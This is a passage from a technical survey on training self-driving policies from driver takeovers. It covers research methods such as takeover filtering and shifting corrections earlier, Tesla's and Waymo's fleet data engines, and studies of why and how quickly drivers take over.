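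| With more urgent wording in the takeover labels | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| With warnings for the second before each takeover | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| With practice in reconstructed scenes | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

The takeovers brought nearly all of the improvement in the success rate. Each later addition changed it by about one route in 220. The warnings mainly increased the distance in time to other vehicles, as one would expect if the warnings taught the VLA to react earlier. But this measure is an average over all encounters within 100 meters, so it does not show how often the car nearly hit something.

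For the practice in the last row, the VLA proposes eight responses to a recorded situation, and a simple simulation runs each one forward for two seconds. The reward decreases with distance from the path the program took, and a collision subtracts another 30 points. The VLA can therefore try actions that nobody demonstrated, although the reward still favors staying close to the program's path. Without the collision penalty, the average time-to-collision dropped from 8.16 to 7.54 seconds.

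Gao and colleagues also varied the share of takeover data in training. A share of one fifth worked best, and takeover data alone worked worst. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the program has information that the VLA's front camera cannot show. Theory predicts the same limit for a learner that cannot represent its expert.

Using a program that monitors every moment and applies the same criteria each time removes much of the difficulty of real takeover data. PDM-Lite completes only 83.49% of the routes without a violation, but it avoids the problem that human drivers get distracted and sometimes take over for reasons unrelated to how the car is driving, such as wanting to stop for coffee.

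### Takeovers that were not the policy's fault

Two studies began with real disengagements and had to separate the policy's failures from everything else. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, analyzed 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. Their method looks for a reason behind each one, and it accepts only one kind of reason: another road user did something that the policy had rarely or never encountered in training. It works as follows:

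1. A prediction model learns from the policy's training history how road users normally move.
2. For each road user in the recording, the model generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead.
3. If the person or vehicle ends up somewhere with a probability below 0.01% under these predictions, the movement counts as out-of-distribution.
4. The first such movement marks the start of the reason, and the takeover marks its end.
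5. If nobody moved unusually, the method classifies the takeover as casual and discards it.

In one recording, the model predicted that a pedestrian would let the car pass, but the pedestrian sped up. The reason for the takeover began at that moment.

The policy trains on the remaining cases in a simulator, using reinforcement learning. In some runs, the pedestrian speeds up as in the recording. In others, the pedestrian reacts normally to the car from that moment on, so the danger probably won't occur. The mixture should teach the policy to handle the unusual movement without stopping for every pedestrian.

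Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of a vehicle cutting in abruptly. After training on fewer than 5% of each kind, the policy passed 82% of the crossing cases and 81% of the cut-in cases, compared with 55% and 58% after reinforcement learning on plain replays. When they picked the point where the cause of the takeover began at random, the policy passed only about half of the cases and often got stuck. When practice began at the moment of the takeover, the policy hardly improved, because the mistake had already happened.

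The evidence that the filter recognizes unnecessary takeovers is weaker. Zhou and colleagues used 2,400 frames of normal driving as stand-ins for casual takeovers, and the method correctly found no reason for a takeover in 92.5% of them. But most of those frames probably contained nothing alarming. Real drivers who take over unnecessarily have often seen something that looked dangerous, and those takeovers are harder to distinguish from ones prompted by a failure.

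The filter would also discard real failures in which everyone else behaved normally. The most common problem in Ren and colleagues' logs was navigation, such as failing to make a right turn, which can happen without any other road user doing anything strange. The filter might also discard a takeover at a red light. The method considers where road users are and how they move, but not the color of the signal, so a car ahead that drives through a red light may look like ordinary traffic.

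In *DTCCL*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a different filter for autonomous buses. They reconstructed each disengagement in a simulator, let the policy drive, and kept the 756 cases in which it consistently failed. This filter can keep failures such as missing a turn or running a red light, but it discards those the simulator can't reproduce, such as when low sun blinded a camera.

Buses drive fixed routes, so their failures cluster at a few places and a policy can easily memorize them. The bus study therefore adds altered copies of each case. Safe copies move the bus slightly or remove road users who don't affect it. Unsafe copies create a danger, for instance by inserting a slow vehicle in front of the bus. Training includes a contrastive loss, which makes the network represent the original case more like the safe copy than the unsafe one:

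$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+e^{s^-/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the similarity between the network's internal representations of the original and the safe copy, and $s^-$ is the same measure for the original and the unsafe copy. $\tau$ sets how strongly a difference between the two similarities counts. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and the similarities are 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.31. It falls to 0.02 if the similarity to the unsafe copy drops to 0.5. The policy is never trained to imitate actions in the unsafe copies, because the driver's correction no longer fits the altered scene.

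The researchers tested the policies in simulation on more than 2,500 scenes from past disengagements. On a combined measure of safety, comfort and progress, the original policy scored 44.56, and direct imitation of the corrections raised this to 51.53. Adding safe copies alone did not help (51.23), while the full method reached 69.66. The paper reports a 48.6% improvement, but these scores imply 56% over the original policy and 35% over direct imitation. Most of the gain came from longer times to collision and more progress along the route. The score for avoiding collisions rose only from 94.61 to 96.48.

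In one of the bus cases, the perception system recognized a red light, but the policy still planned to drive on, and the safety driver intervened. After retraining, the policy planned to stop in the same scene. It may have learned only to stop at that junction, which the bus passes repeatedly on its fixed route, rather than to stop at red lights in general.

### Moving a late correction earlier

Ren and colleagues used takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. After removing recordings with missing sensor data or gaps in the car's path, they had 11,162 segments. Problems with braking, traffic signals and other matters made up only 8.4% of the raw logs. The researchers did not try to remove unnecessary takeovers, but their method checks moment by moment whether the recorded path is a good training target.

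The policy plans six seconds ahead, so its training target at any moment is the path the car took over the next six seconds. If the driver took over two seconds into that path, the target contains two seconds of the policy's mistake followed by four seconds of correction. A policy trained to imitate it will learn to make the mistake and then correct it.

To obtain a better target, the method starts the correction earlier. Let $p(s)$ be the car's position $s$ seconds from now. Shifting the path by $\Delta$ seconds gives

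$$p_\Delta(s)=p(s+\Delta)-p(\Delta)$$

The subtraction makes the new path start at the car's current position. Suppose a car is driving straight at 10 meters per second, and in two seconds the driver will take over, slow down and steer left. The table shows the distances forward and to the left, in meters, for a shift of one second.

| Seconds from now | Recorded path | Path shifted by 1 second |
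|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 forward, 0 left | 10 forward, 0 left |
| 2 | 20 forward, 0 left | 19 forward, 1 left |
| 3 | 29 forward, 1 left | 27 forward, 3 left |
| 4 | 37 forward, 3 left | 35 forward, 4 left |

For example, the car was 10 meters forward after one second, and 29 meters forward and 1 meter left after three. The shifted path therefore puts it 19 meters forward and 1 meter left after two seconds. If a worker is standing 28 meters ahead, the recorded path is less than a meter to the left at that distance, while the shifted path is more than three meters to the left.

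The method creates five such paths, with shifts from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. A path with a large shift can start in the middle of the driver's swerve, when the car was already pointing in another direction. The method therefore rejects a shifted path if its initial speed differs from the car's current speed by more than 5 meters per second, or if its initial heading differs from the car's by more than 30 degrees. The method doesn't calculate how other road users would have reacted to the earlier maneuver.

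An earlier correction doesn't help if the takeover was unnecessary, so the method also considers the 32 paths that the deployed policy proposed. It adds three copies of each, randomly stretched or shrunk forward and sideways. A path shrunk by 20% in the forward direction, for instance, represents slower driving. With the recorded path and the five shifted ones, this gives 134 candidates for every moment.

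### Choosing the training target

A separate network scores the candidates. It learns partly by picking the candidate closest to the path that the car really took. This is sensible for normal driving and for the driver's own driving after a takeover. In the last six seconds before a takeover, when the recorded path contains the suspected mistake, this part of the training counts only a tenth as much. A second loss then lowers the score of the recorded path:

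$$L=\ln\big(1+e^{\,s_{\text{rec}}-\bar{s}}\big)$$

Here $s_{\text{rec}}$ is the score of the recorded path and $\bar{s}$ is a kind of average over the alternatives. The loss is 1.31 if the recorded path scores one point above that average and 0.31 if it scores one point below. This loss reflects only the assumption that the recorded path was probably worse than the alternatives as a group. It doesn't single out a best alternative, because nobody drove the alternatives and any one of them could have led to a crash. The penalty also applies before unnecessary takeovers, so it sometimes lowers the score of a path that was fine.

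The method replaces a training target only in those six seconds, and only if the best candidate scores more than 0.1 above the recorded path. It replaced 34.39% of the targets in that window. Training on the revised targets then updates only the parts of the policy that propose and select paths. The scoring network runs only on the developers' computers, so the car needs no extra computing power.

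The scores are useful but far from exact. On ordinary expert driving, the path the network chose was on average 1.56 meters from the expert's over six seconds, compared with 0.33 meters for the best available candidate and 5.00 meters for a random choice. That test contained no takeovers, so it does not directly measure how well the network recognizes a bad plan.

### Results in reconstructed scenes

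Ren and colleagues tested the policies in closed loop on takeovers held out of training. They rebuilt these scenes with 4D Gaussian splatting, which turns recordings into a moving three-dimensional scene, so the simulator can render what the car's sensors would register from a new position. The case numbers below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Situation | Cases | Before retraining | Direct imitation | Full method |
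|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation solved 26 more cases than the original policy, and the full method solved 37 more than direct imitation. The second difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test cases. Both methods used the same takeovers, so in this comparison improving the targets contributed more than adding the takeovers did.

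Direct imitation made driving worse in two situations. It lost five cases when other vehicles cut in and one when the car had to pass an obstacle. These losses are too small to prove that copying late corrections does harm, but they are consistent with that explanation, because a policy that has learned to brake late has little time left when another car cuts in.

In one test scene with a pedestrian, the original policy braked at about 2.5 meters per second squared and hit the person. The retrained policy braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8, and came almost to a stop.

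Other ways of using the same data did less well. Adjusting the targets with fixed costs and constraints gave a success rate of 71.89%, choosing them by predefined rules gave 75.13%, and training the policy directly to maximize the network's score gave 77.34%. Ren and colleagues suspect that this last method led the policy to propose paths unlike those the scoring network had learned from, which made the scores less reliable.

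They also tested versions of the method with parts removed or changed. The number of valid test cases varied slightly, so the full method's success rate is about 81.4% in these comparisons.

| Change to the method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No stretched or shrunk copies of the policy's paths | 73.23% |
| Five such copies of each path instead of three | 78.62% |
| One shifted correction instead of five | 75.25% |
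| Three shifted corrections instead of five | 75.93% |
| Pairwise preferences, similar to *TakeAD*'s | 76.31% |
| No penalty on the recorded path before a takeover | 77.16% |
| Targets replaced whenever any candidate scored higher | 79.36% |

Shifted corrections are not enough by themselves, since the method did no better than direct imitation without the altered copies of the policy's own paths. Replacing targets more freely, which changed 77.87% of them instead of about a third, also hurt performance. The results are sensitive to settings in ways that are hard to explain. Going from one shifted correction to three added less than a point, but going from three to five added more than five points. All these versions ran on the same benchmark as the main comparison, so the figure of 81.60% is somewhat optimistic if the researchers chose the settings by these results.

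The original policy passed 71% of scenes taken from real takeovers, with no driver intervening. Some of those takeovers may have been unnecessary, some reconstructed scenes may have been easier than the real ones, or the test may have missed what bothered the driver. The checks that Ren and colleagues name cover valid output and collisions with road users, obstacles and curbs. They do not cover route following, although navigation was the most common problem in the logs. They also do not measure progress, so a policy that had become too hesitant could score well.

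Other traffic in the scenes follows its recorded path whatever the car does. A driver who would have braked to let the car merge doesn't, and a vehicle behind doesn't slow down when the car stops earlier than it did in the recording. A good maneuver can therefore fail, and a bad one can succeed because nobody swerves or brakes in response and causes a different accident. The situations that improved most were left turns across oncoming traffic and narrow encounters with it, where drivers normally adjust to each other.

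Every test scene came from a takeover, so the results cover only situations that had already alarmed a driver. They cannot show whether the policy became worse at ordinary driving or still makes mistakes that drivers don't notice.

Ren and colleagues report no road trial of the retrained policy, though they describe the method as a practical way to update production cars over the air. The survey of post-training by Yang and colleagues lists limited evaluation on real vehicles among the field's main difficulties. One exception is World Engine, which generates dangerous variations of fleet recordings for training. According to Ren and colleagues, World Engine reported improvements in road tests.

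## How companies say their fleets find and fix errors

Ren and colleagues retrained a policy once on takeovers from production cars and tested it in reconstructed scenes. Car companies describe a continuous cycle in which they find errors across a whole fleet, collect similar cases, retrain the software and send it back to the cars. Engineers call this a data engine, and most public knowledge of it comes from the companies' own talks, patents, blog posts and letters to regulators.

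Such documents are better evidence of how a method works than of how well it works. A patent proves that a company had worked out a method by the filing date, but its cars may never have used it. An engineer who gives a talk knows what the team did, but also chooses which examples to present. Letters to regulators deserve some trust, especially where the company admits something inconvenient. Blog posts are partly advertising. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that the robotaxi company Waymo published its most detailed account to try to build trust after its cars had been in deadly incidents involving pets.

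### From "fleet learning" to shadow mode

Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes a plan for self-driving cars that the carmaker Tesla published in July 2016. Tesla expected worldwide regulatory approval to require about 6 billion miles of driving, and said its "fleet learning" was then just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate, reaching the total would take about five and a half years. But readers can't tell from the number of miles driven what, if anything, a network learned from them.

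In a letter about its 2017 testing (quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International), Tesla told the California Department of Motor Vehicles that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing autonomous features in shadow mode. The features ran in the background without controlling the car, and Tesla compared their output with what drivers did and with Autopilot, its existing driver-assistance system. Tesla said this gave it billions of miles of driving data.

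The California DMV collects disengagement reports from companies that test autonomous cars in the state. Tesla had a reason to stress shadow mode because it had no disengagements to report, having done no autonomous testing on California's public roads that year. That admission is credible, but the billions of miles are harder to interpret because Tesla did not state how much data each mile produced or how much of that data went into training.

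Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said at a company event in 2019 that the network was learning regardless of whether Autopilot was on. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), the writer welcomed this as a definitive answer to a question he or she had been asking experts for years. Taken literally, Musk's statement is misleading. In the process that Tesla's engineers have described, the car only selects and uploads recordings, and the learning happens later on the company's computers.

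### How a trigger finds a bicycle on a car rack

Andrej Karpathy's patent *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (2025) is the most detailed first-hand description of that process. Karpathy led Tesla's AI team when the company filed the European application in 2019, and the patent office did not grant it until 2025, so the design is older than the year suggests. Its central part is the trigger, a rule or small classifier in the car that selects which moments to save and upload.

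One of the patent's examples is a bicycle that a car carries on its back. A network that mistook it for a bicycle with a rider might brake for a cyclist who isn't there. To learn the difference, the network needs many images of carried bicycles, and ordinary driving provides few. The engineers can get them as follows:

1. Someone notices the error, and the engineers label a small set of images with and without a carried bicycle. A hundred or a thousand may be enough.
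2. They feed these images to a copy of the network that runs in the cars and record the output of one of its inner layers. A small classifier learns to recognize carried bicycles from this output.
3. They send the classifier to the fleet over the air, without changing the software that drives the car.
4. Each car scores its camera images. When a score is high enough, the car uploads the images along with details such as its speed, its steering angle and whether automated driving was on.
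5. A person or a more accurate network discards the false finds, and the engineers label the rest.
6. The engineers retrain the driving network on the larger collection, keep some of the new images for testing, and send the new version to the cars.

The score in step 4 can be as simple as

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the output of the inner layer, for example 1,024 numbers, $w$ is an equally long list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. A score near 1 means that the image probably contains a carried bicycle, and a score near −1 means that it probably doesn't. With a threshold of 0.5, the car would upload an image that scores 0.7.

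The car has to calculate $h$ anyway, so each classifier adds little computation, and Karpathy imagines a car running 20 to 40 of them at once. But if the inner layer responds the same way to carried and ridden bicycles, no choice of weights can separate them. The engineers would then have to try an earlier layer, which may preserve more detail.

A classifier trained on a few hundred images will also miss bicycles carried on cars at unusual angles, although those images may be among the most useful. Karpathy offers a remedy that would help with things that stay in one place, but not with a bicycle on a moving car. If enough cars report the same obstruction on a highway ramp, the server can request images from every car nearby, whatever its classifier's score.

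Engineers can attach further conditions to a trigger. A car might upload at most once every 30 minutes, only at dusk, or only if the driver has just braked or automated driving has just ended. A takeover can therefore cause a car to save a recording, but the early data engine trains on labels for what the image contains, such as a bicycle on a rack, and not on the driver's correction. HG-DAgger, by contrast, trains a model to copy the corrections.

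### Seven rounds to replace the radar

In a 2021 conference talk, Karpathy described how Tesla used its data engine to get its cars to judge the distance and speed of other vehicles with cameras alone, so that it could stop installing radar. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), the team spent four months developing more than 200 triggers. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* puts the number at 221. Some triggers responded to conflicts between two cameras or between the cameras and the radar. Others detected situations that engineers expected to be difficult, such as tunnel exits and cars with objects on top.

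The team trained a first network and ran it in shadow mode in customers' cars, comparing its output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behavior. Triggers flagged errors and special cases, and the team corrected the labels or added data before starting the next round. The process took seven rounds. According to Dynamically Typed, wrong predictions also became tests for later versions.

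Software did much of the labeling, using later images in each complete recording to work out what earlier ones contained. For example, a car half hidden by dust in one image is easier to locate if later images show it in full view. Radar data and human reviewers helped check the labels, but Karpathy did not say how much human work this took.

The finished dataset held one million ten-second videos with 6 billion labeled objects. The videos total about 2,800 hours of driving, or less than 200,000 miles even at 70 miles per hour. Three years earlier, Tesla had told the DMV about billions of miles. The fleet's size evidently helped Tesla find rare moments, but the network trained on only a tiny fraction of what the fleet drove.

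When an audience member asked whether software could write the triggers, Karpathy doubted it. He said that general triggers would not match the ways the network fails, and that a person has to sense that something like a tunnel exit will be hard. This kind of data engine can turn a few examples of a known problem into thousands, but it helps much less with a problem that nobody has thought of and that causes no disagreement between sensors.

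### What shadow mode can compare

Shadow mode works best for predictions that can be checked within a few seconds. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) describes software that predicted when other cars would cut in, which Tesla ran in shadow mode before switching it on in customers' cars. The recording shows whether the other car moved into the lane, so nobody has to label it.

A planned path is harder to judge. Suppose the software planned to merge in front of a truck, but the driver waited and merged behind it. The recording contains both the plan and what the driver did, but it can't show whether the truck would have slowed down, because the car never merged in front of it.

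In shadow mode, the software's errors can't build up. If it plans to steer slightly too far left, the human driver still keeps the car in the middle of the lane, and the next image is taken from there. Shadow mode is therefore an open-loop test, even though it runs live in traffic, and its recordings are not on-policy data.

Even when the software and the driver clearly disagree, the software may not be wrong. Su, who interviewed engineers at Chinese driving-technology companies for the industry site 42HOW, reports that carmakers there often treat any difference between software and driver as a case worth uploading. But drivers make mistakes, and two good drivers may handle the same situation differently. One engineer, Wang Haowei, proposed treating a large difference as the driver's error and a small one as the software's. This makes sense in his example of a driver who presses the accelerator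 instead of the brake, but it would be dangerous as a general rule, because the difference is also large when a driver brakes hard for a child the software has missed.

Engineers also may not know which part of the software was wrong. If the software planned to brake and the driver didn't, it may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there, or it may have predicted that a neighboring car would cut in. Engineers have to trace the cause by hand, which is expensive, and Su writes that much of the uploaded data is useless. Comparing the software's plan with the driver's actions also misses some errors. If the software briefly loses track of a vehicle and a later processing step fills the gap, the plan still matches what the driver does, and the car uploads nothing unless the developers also compare the two steps.

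Su also found reasons to doubt how much carmakers used shadow mode. The most common driver-assistance chip in Chinese cars at the time did not allow carmakers to run shadow software, so they would have needed a second chip in each car. Some carmakers that had advertised shadow mode later said they were not yet using the data. The method may be more common now. Ren and colleagues' data shows that at least one production fleet in China has since returned many recordings, but these are of takeovers rather than shadow-mode disagreements.

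Developers can use simulation to estimate what would have happened if a car had acted differently. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator that starts with a real event and continues it with generated camera and lidar (laser scanner) data, even when the simulated car does something the real car didn't. The model also estimates how other drivers would react, so the result is only as accurate as the model.

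### What Tesla does with takeovers

Tesla has since replaced the separate programs for perception and planning with a single network that turns camera images into steering and acceleration. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained the change in an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*. His example was a large puddle on a two-way street. A sensible driver goes around it through the empty oncoming lane, but engineers find it hard to write a rule that weighs the discomfort of a puddle against the risk of an oncoming car.

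Such a network can learn more from a recording than a perception network could, because the driver's steering and braking can serve as the label. Elluswamy said the fleet supplies far more driving than Tesla could store. To choose from it, Tesla uses triggers, small networks that look for particular scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. The rare cases he showed all came from manual driving.

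He did not mention takeovers. Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for approval in Europe, likewise describes a network that learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving. The part of the training that Tesla's staff have explained is therefore behavior cloning on carefully chosen situations. Like any behavior cloning, it covers few of the situations that the policy's own mistakes create.

Tesla collects takeovers and has begun to ask drivers about them more insistently. After a takeover from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's current driver-assistance system, the screen used to show a request for feedback that disappeared after a few seconds. Electrek reported in May 2026 that, since an update in late April, the request stays until the driver picks a reason or records a voice message. The request reads "Why did you intervene?", and Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen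 with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) lists the possible answers as Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical.

These answers could help developers remove takeovers that corrected nothing, such as planned turns, before training. But a driver who can't dismiss the question may tap the nearest button. "Critical" also covers both a missed red light and a missed pedestrian, though a driver can say which it was in a voice message, much like the operators who gave explanations in Bahety and colleagues' robot experiment. Neither outlet explains how an answer affects training, so the link between Tesla's takeovers and its policy remains an inference.

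Not every takeover reaches Tesla with usable video. Tesla states in its *Data Provision Disclosure* that owners have to opt in to what it calls Fleet Learning, that cars collect video clips for it only in limited scenarios, and that the data may not cover an entire event. A clip that began at the moment of the takeover would lack the preceding seconds, which Ren and colleagues needed to move a late correction earlier.

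### Waymo's automated critic

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, so nobody in the car can take over. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the company finds errors without driver takeovers. Waymo has trained a model called the Critic to judge how well a car drives, and uses it in two learning loops.

The inner loop runs in simulation, where the policy practices by reinforcement learning. The outer loop starts on the road:

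1. The Critic searches the recordings of driverless trips and flags poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did, and the policy trains on them.
3. The new policy drives in the simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem is gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version only if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

By August 2026 the Critic was examining millions of road miles a week, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It looks for danger, traffic violations, and discomfort such as rough braking. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities. Remote staff who assist a stuck car could be another source of corrections, but Waymo doesn't mention them in either post.

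This arrangement can detect wrongly learned goals even when no driver intervenes. If a car smoothly follows another through a red light, a critic that checks every trip against traffic law can find the violation afterward. The critic can also use the recording of what happened next, which the policy did not have when it made its decision.

However, the policy, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model. If that model misreads a rare type of signal, the policy may run it, the Critic may not flag the error, and the simulator may repeat the mistake when it recreates the scene. Waymo acknowledges a version of this risk, writing that without a discerning critic, the driving software would be "grading its own homework". Reports from riders and residents are useful because they don't depend on the model, although a passenger looking at a phone won't notice the car running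 a red light.

As in Ren and colleagues' method, nobody drove a better alternative, so Waymo has to rely on its models to identify one. Waymo doesn't explain in its two posts how it chooses between alternatives or how accurate those choices are.

Waymo argues that its driverless miles reveal situations that people supervising the car would unconsciously correct. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported that Waymo executives have also criticized competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems. The argument is still sound, because a takeover ends the policy's run before the log can record whether the policy would have recovered or what it would have done next. Driverless logs do record this, but collecting them puts the public at risk.

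The table compares what reveals an error in each system and what the network then learns from.

| System | What reveals an error | What the network learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's camera network, 2021 | Triggers written by engineers, including disagreements between sensors | Labeled objects |
| Tesla's end-to-end network, 2025 | Triggers, small networks and failed predictions | Human driving in rare situations |
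| Shadow mode in Su's interviews | A difference between the driver and the software | The driver's behavior, if engineers judge it better |
| Ren and colleagues' production cars | A driver's takeover | The correction, often moved earlier, or another path that scores higher |
| Waymo's driverless cars | The Critic, riders and communities | Alternatives that Waymo generates |

### Claims of improvement, with and without numbers

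Karpathy writes in the patent that the retrained network will detect tunnel exits more accurately, but gives no figure. TechTalks quotes him as saying in the 2021 talk that the camera system had become a hundred times better than the radar. Dynamically Typed reports from the same talk that the camera system had higher precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects detected) than the old combination of cameras and radar. Precision and recall measure perception, so they don't show how much better the car drove.

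Elluswamy showed one example of a corrected failure. An earlier version of the policy had passed too close to a pedestrian who came out from behind a car. The newer version moved aside much sooner in a simulator that generates video for all eight cameras. Tesla keeps a database of such failures and replays them with new versions, which is a sensible closed-loop test, but he gave no overall success rate. He also warned that a policy can score very well on recordings and still drive badly.

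Tesla reports fewer collisions with its system on than in manually driven Teslas, but says the comparison is observational and doesn't account for traffic density, weather or time of day. Drivers supervise the system, so its record also benefits from crashes they prevent by taking over. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. This figure reflects the software more directly because nobody in the car can take over, but it doesn't compare one version of the policy with the next.

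To measure what a data engine contributes, a company would have to train two versions of the same network, one with the cases its fleet sent back and one without them, and test both on failures that neither had trained on. Without this comparison, any improvement could come from a larger network, better sensors or more ordinary driving data. Ren and colleagues made such a comparison, but neither Tesla nor Waymo reports one in these accounts.

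## When people take over, and what disengagement counts measure

Training on takeovers works best if drivers take over promptly, and only because the policy is about to make a mistake. Researchers who filmed and interviewed drivers found that drivers take over for many other reasons. These findings are also relevant to disengagement counts, which regulators, companies and car owners have used to judge how well software drives.

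### Why drivers switch the system off

In *Takeover Context Matters* (2023), Yang, McKerral and colleagues analyzed nearly 740 takeovers by 16 drivers in everyday traffic. Half of the drivers had Cadillacs with Super Cruise, a hands-free system for highways, and half had Teslas with Autopilot. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to group the takeovers by how the car moved in the ten seconds after the driver took control. They then used video, location data and the car's earlier movements to work out likely reasons for the takeovers.

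| What happened after the takeover | Super Cruise | Autopilot | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car continued at highway speed with little change | 143 | 324 | Plenty of space ahead |
| The driver braked from highway speed | 52 | 119 | An exit or slow traffic coming up |
| The driver accelerated from low speed | 12 | 42 | Close behind a slow car |
| The driver braked and steered strongly at low speed | 7 | 25 | Close behind a slow car |
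| The driver swerved right at low speed | 0 | 14 | Close behind a slow car |

The first two groups contain 86% of the takeovers. The researchers attribute these to decisions about the trip or the next maneuver, such as leaving the highway. Gershon, Seaman and colleagues had already separated such strategic and maneuver-level takeovers from control-level ones in a 2021 study of real-world driving. Most of the other 100 takeovers followed an unwanted action by the system, such as Super Cruise slowing sharply or Autopilot turning the wheel a long way.

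That would mean the system's behavior prompted only about one takeover in seven, but nobody asked the drivers for their reasons. In the first two groups, only about 42% of the takeovers with location data were followed within a minute by an exit or smaller road. A driver who calmly took over on an open highway because the car was drifting would also have been counted in the first group. All 16 drivers were men, and the Autopilot recordings date from 2016 to 2018.

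A larger MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, looked at the traffic situation instead of the car's movements. Reviewers went through 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 challenging moments, which they called "tricky situations", so more than half of the disengagements involved none. The reviewers judged that the driver had responded in time in every tricky situation. A summary by the Slashdot reader Rei, in *MIT Study*, gives a slightly lower number of situations and breaks down the responses: the driver anticipated the situation and kept it from developing in 90.6% of cases, and reacted quickly once it had developed in 4.5%.

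Anticipatory takeovers reveal little about whether the policy would have coped, but they may still be good examples of cautious driving.

The finding that no driver was late is weaker than it looks. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer objected that many participants were Tesla owners who had volunteered through flyers and online forums, and that others had received more training than ordinary buyers do. The data also contained no crashes. The reviewers examined only disengagements, so they left out any case in which a driver missed a hazard, did not take over, and was lucky.

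For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users. Some took over because they expected a failure or because the car had run a red light. Others were embarrassed by the car's behavior in front of other drivers, wanted to spare a nervous passenger, were in a hurry, or enjoyed driving. Some tested the limits of each new software release. The interviewees came from online communities, and 91% were men. The study doesn't show how common each reason is, but it shows that a takeover can reflect several kinds of judgment. A driver embarrassed by a car that creeps through junctions may have a valid complaint about it, while one who takes over because they enjoy driving has none.

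Interviewees also switched the system off in bad weather or on unfamiliar roads, before it could fail. Such takeovers keep the policy from driving in those conditions, where developers would want to know how it performs.

Wang and Zhou removed planned maneuvers and unclear cases from their recordings, which left 38% of the takeovers. Unwanted actions accounted for 14% of takeovers in the Super Cruise and Autopilot study, and tricky situations accounted for at most 46% in MIT's. The figures differ partly because each study used different criteria, and none of them measures how many takeovers prevented an error.

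### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from a warning or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. At 30 meters per second (about 67 miles per hour), a car covers 82 meters in that time.

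Average takeover times in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so takeover time depends heavily on circumstances. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. People were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first. Drivers also varied more in experiments with longer averages, so the slowest drivers there were much slower than average.

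Almost all these experiments took place in simulators, where people may expect something to happen. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer measured takeovers on real roads for *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*. Fourteen people each drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month, and the system switched itself off 265 times in 5,514 miles. Drivers took 2.4 seconds to take over if they had been driving hands-free and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on the wheel.

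Drivers were slower to return their attention to the road than their hands to the wheel. The median share of glances at the road fell from 91% before the system switched off to 69% afterward, and drivers took an average of 6.1 seconds to begin looking back at the road. During the first seconds of a correction, the driver may therefore still be looking at the dashboard to find out what happened.

When a policy makes a mistake without noticing it, the driver gets no warning. In experiments that compared takeovers with and without a warning, Zhang and colleagues found that the warning shortened takeover time by 0.58 seconds. A newer review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, puts the effect of alerts at 64.7%. Both reviews support the view that drivers take over more slowly when the policy doesn't notice its error. Traffic lengthened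 takeover times by about half a second in the older review but shortened them in the newer one.

### Attention after a few weeks of use

A driver who has seen a system work well for weeks has less reason to watch it closely. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people for four weeks as they drove cars with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. In the second half of the study, they were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. This behavior increased from the first half to the second in two of the three groups, and was common from the start in the third.

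An earlier study of 20 drivers had pointed the same way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reported in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that signs of inattention more than doubled after a month with Pilot Assist. IIHS has since linked to a revised version of the paper, so the exact size of the increase is somewhat uncertain.

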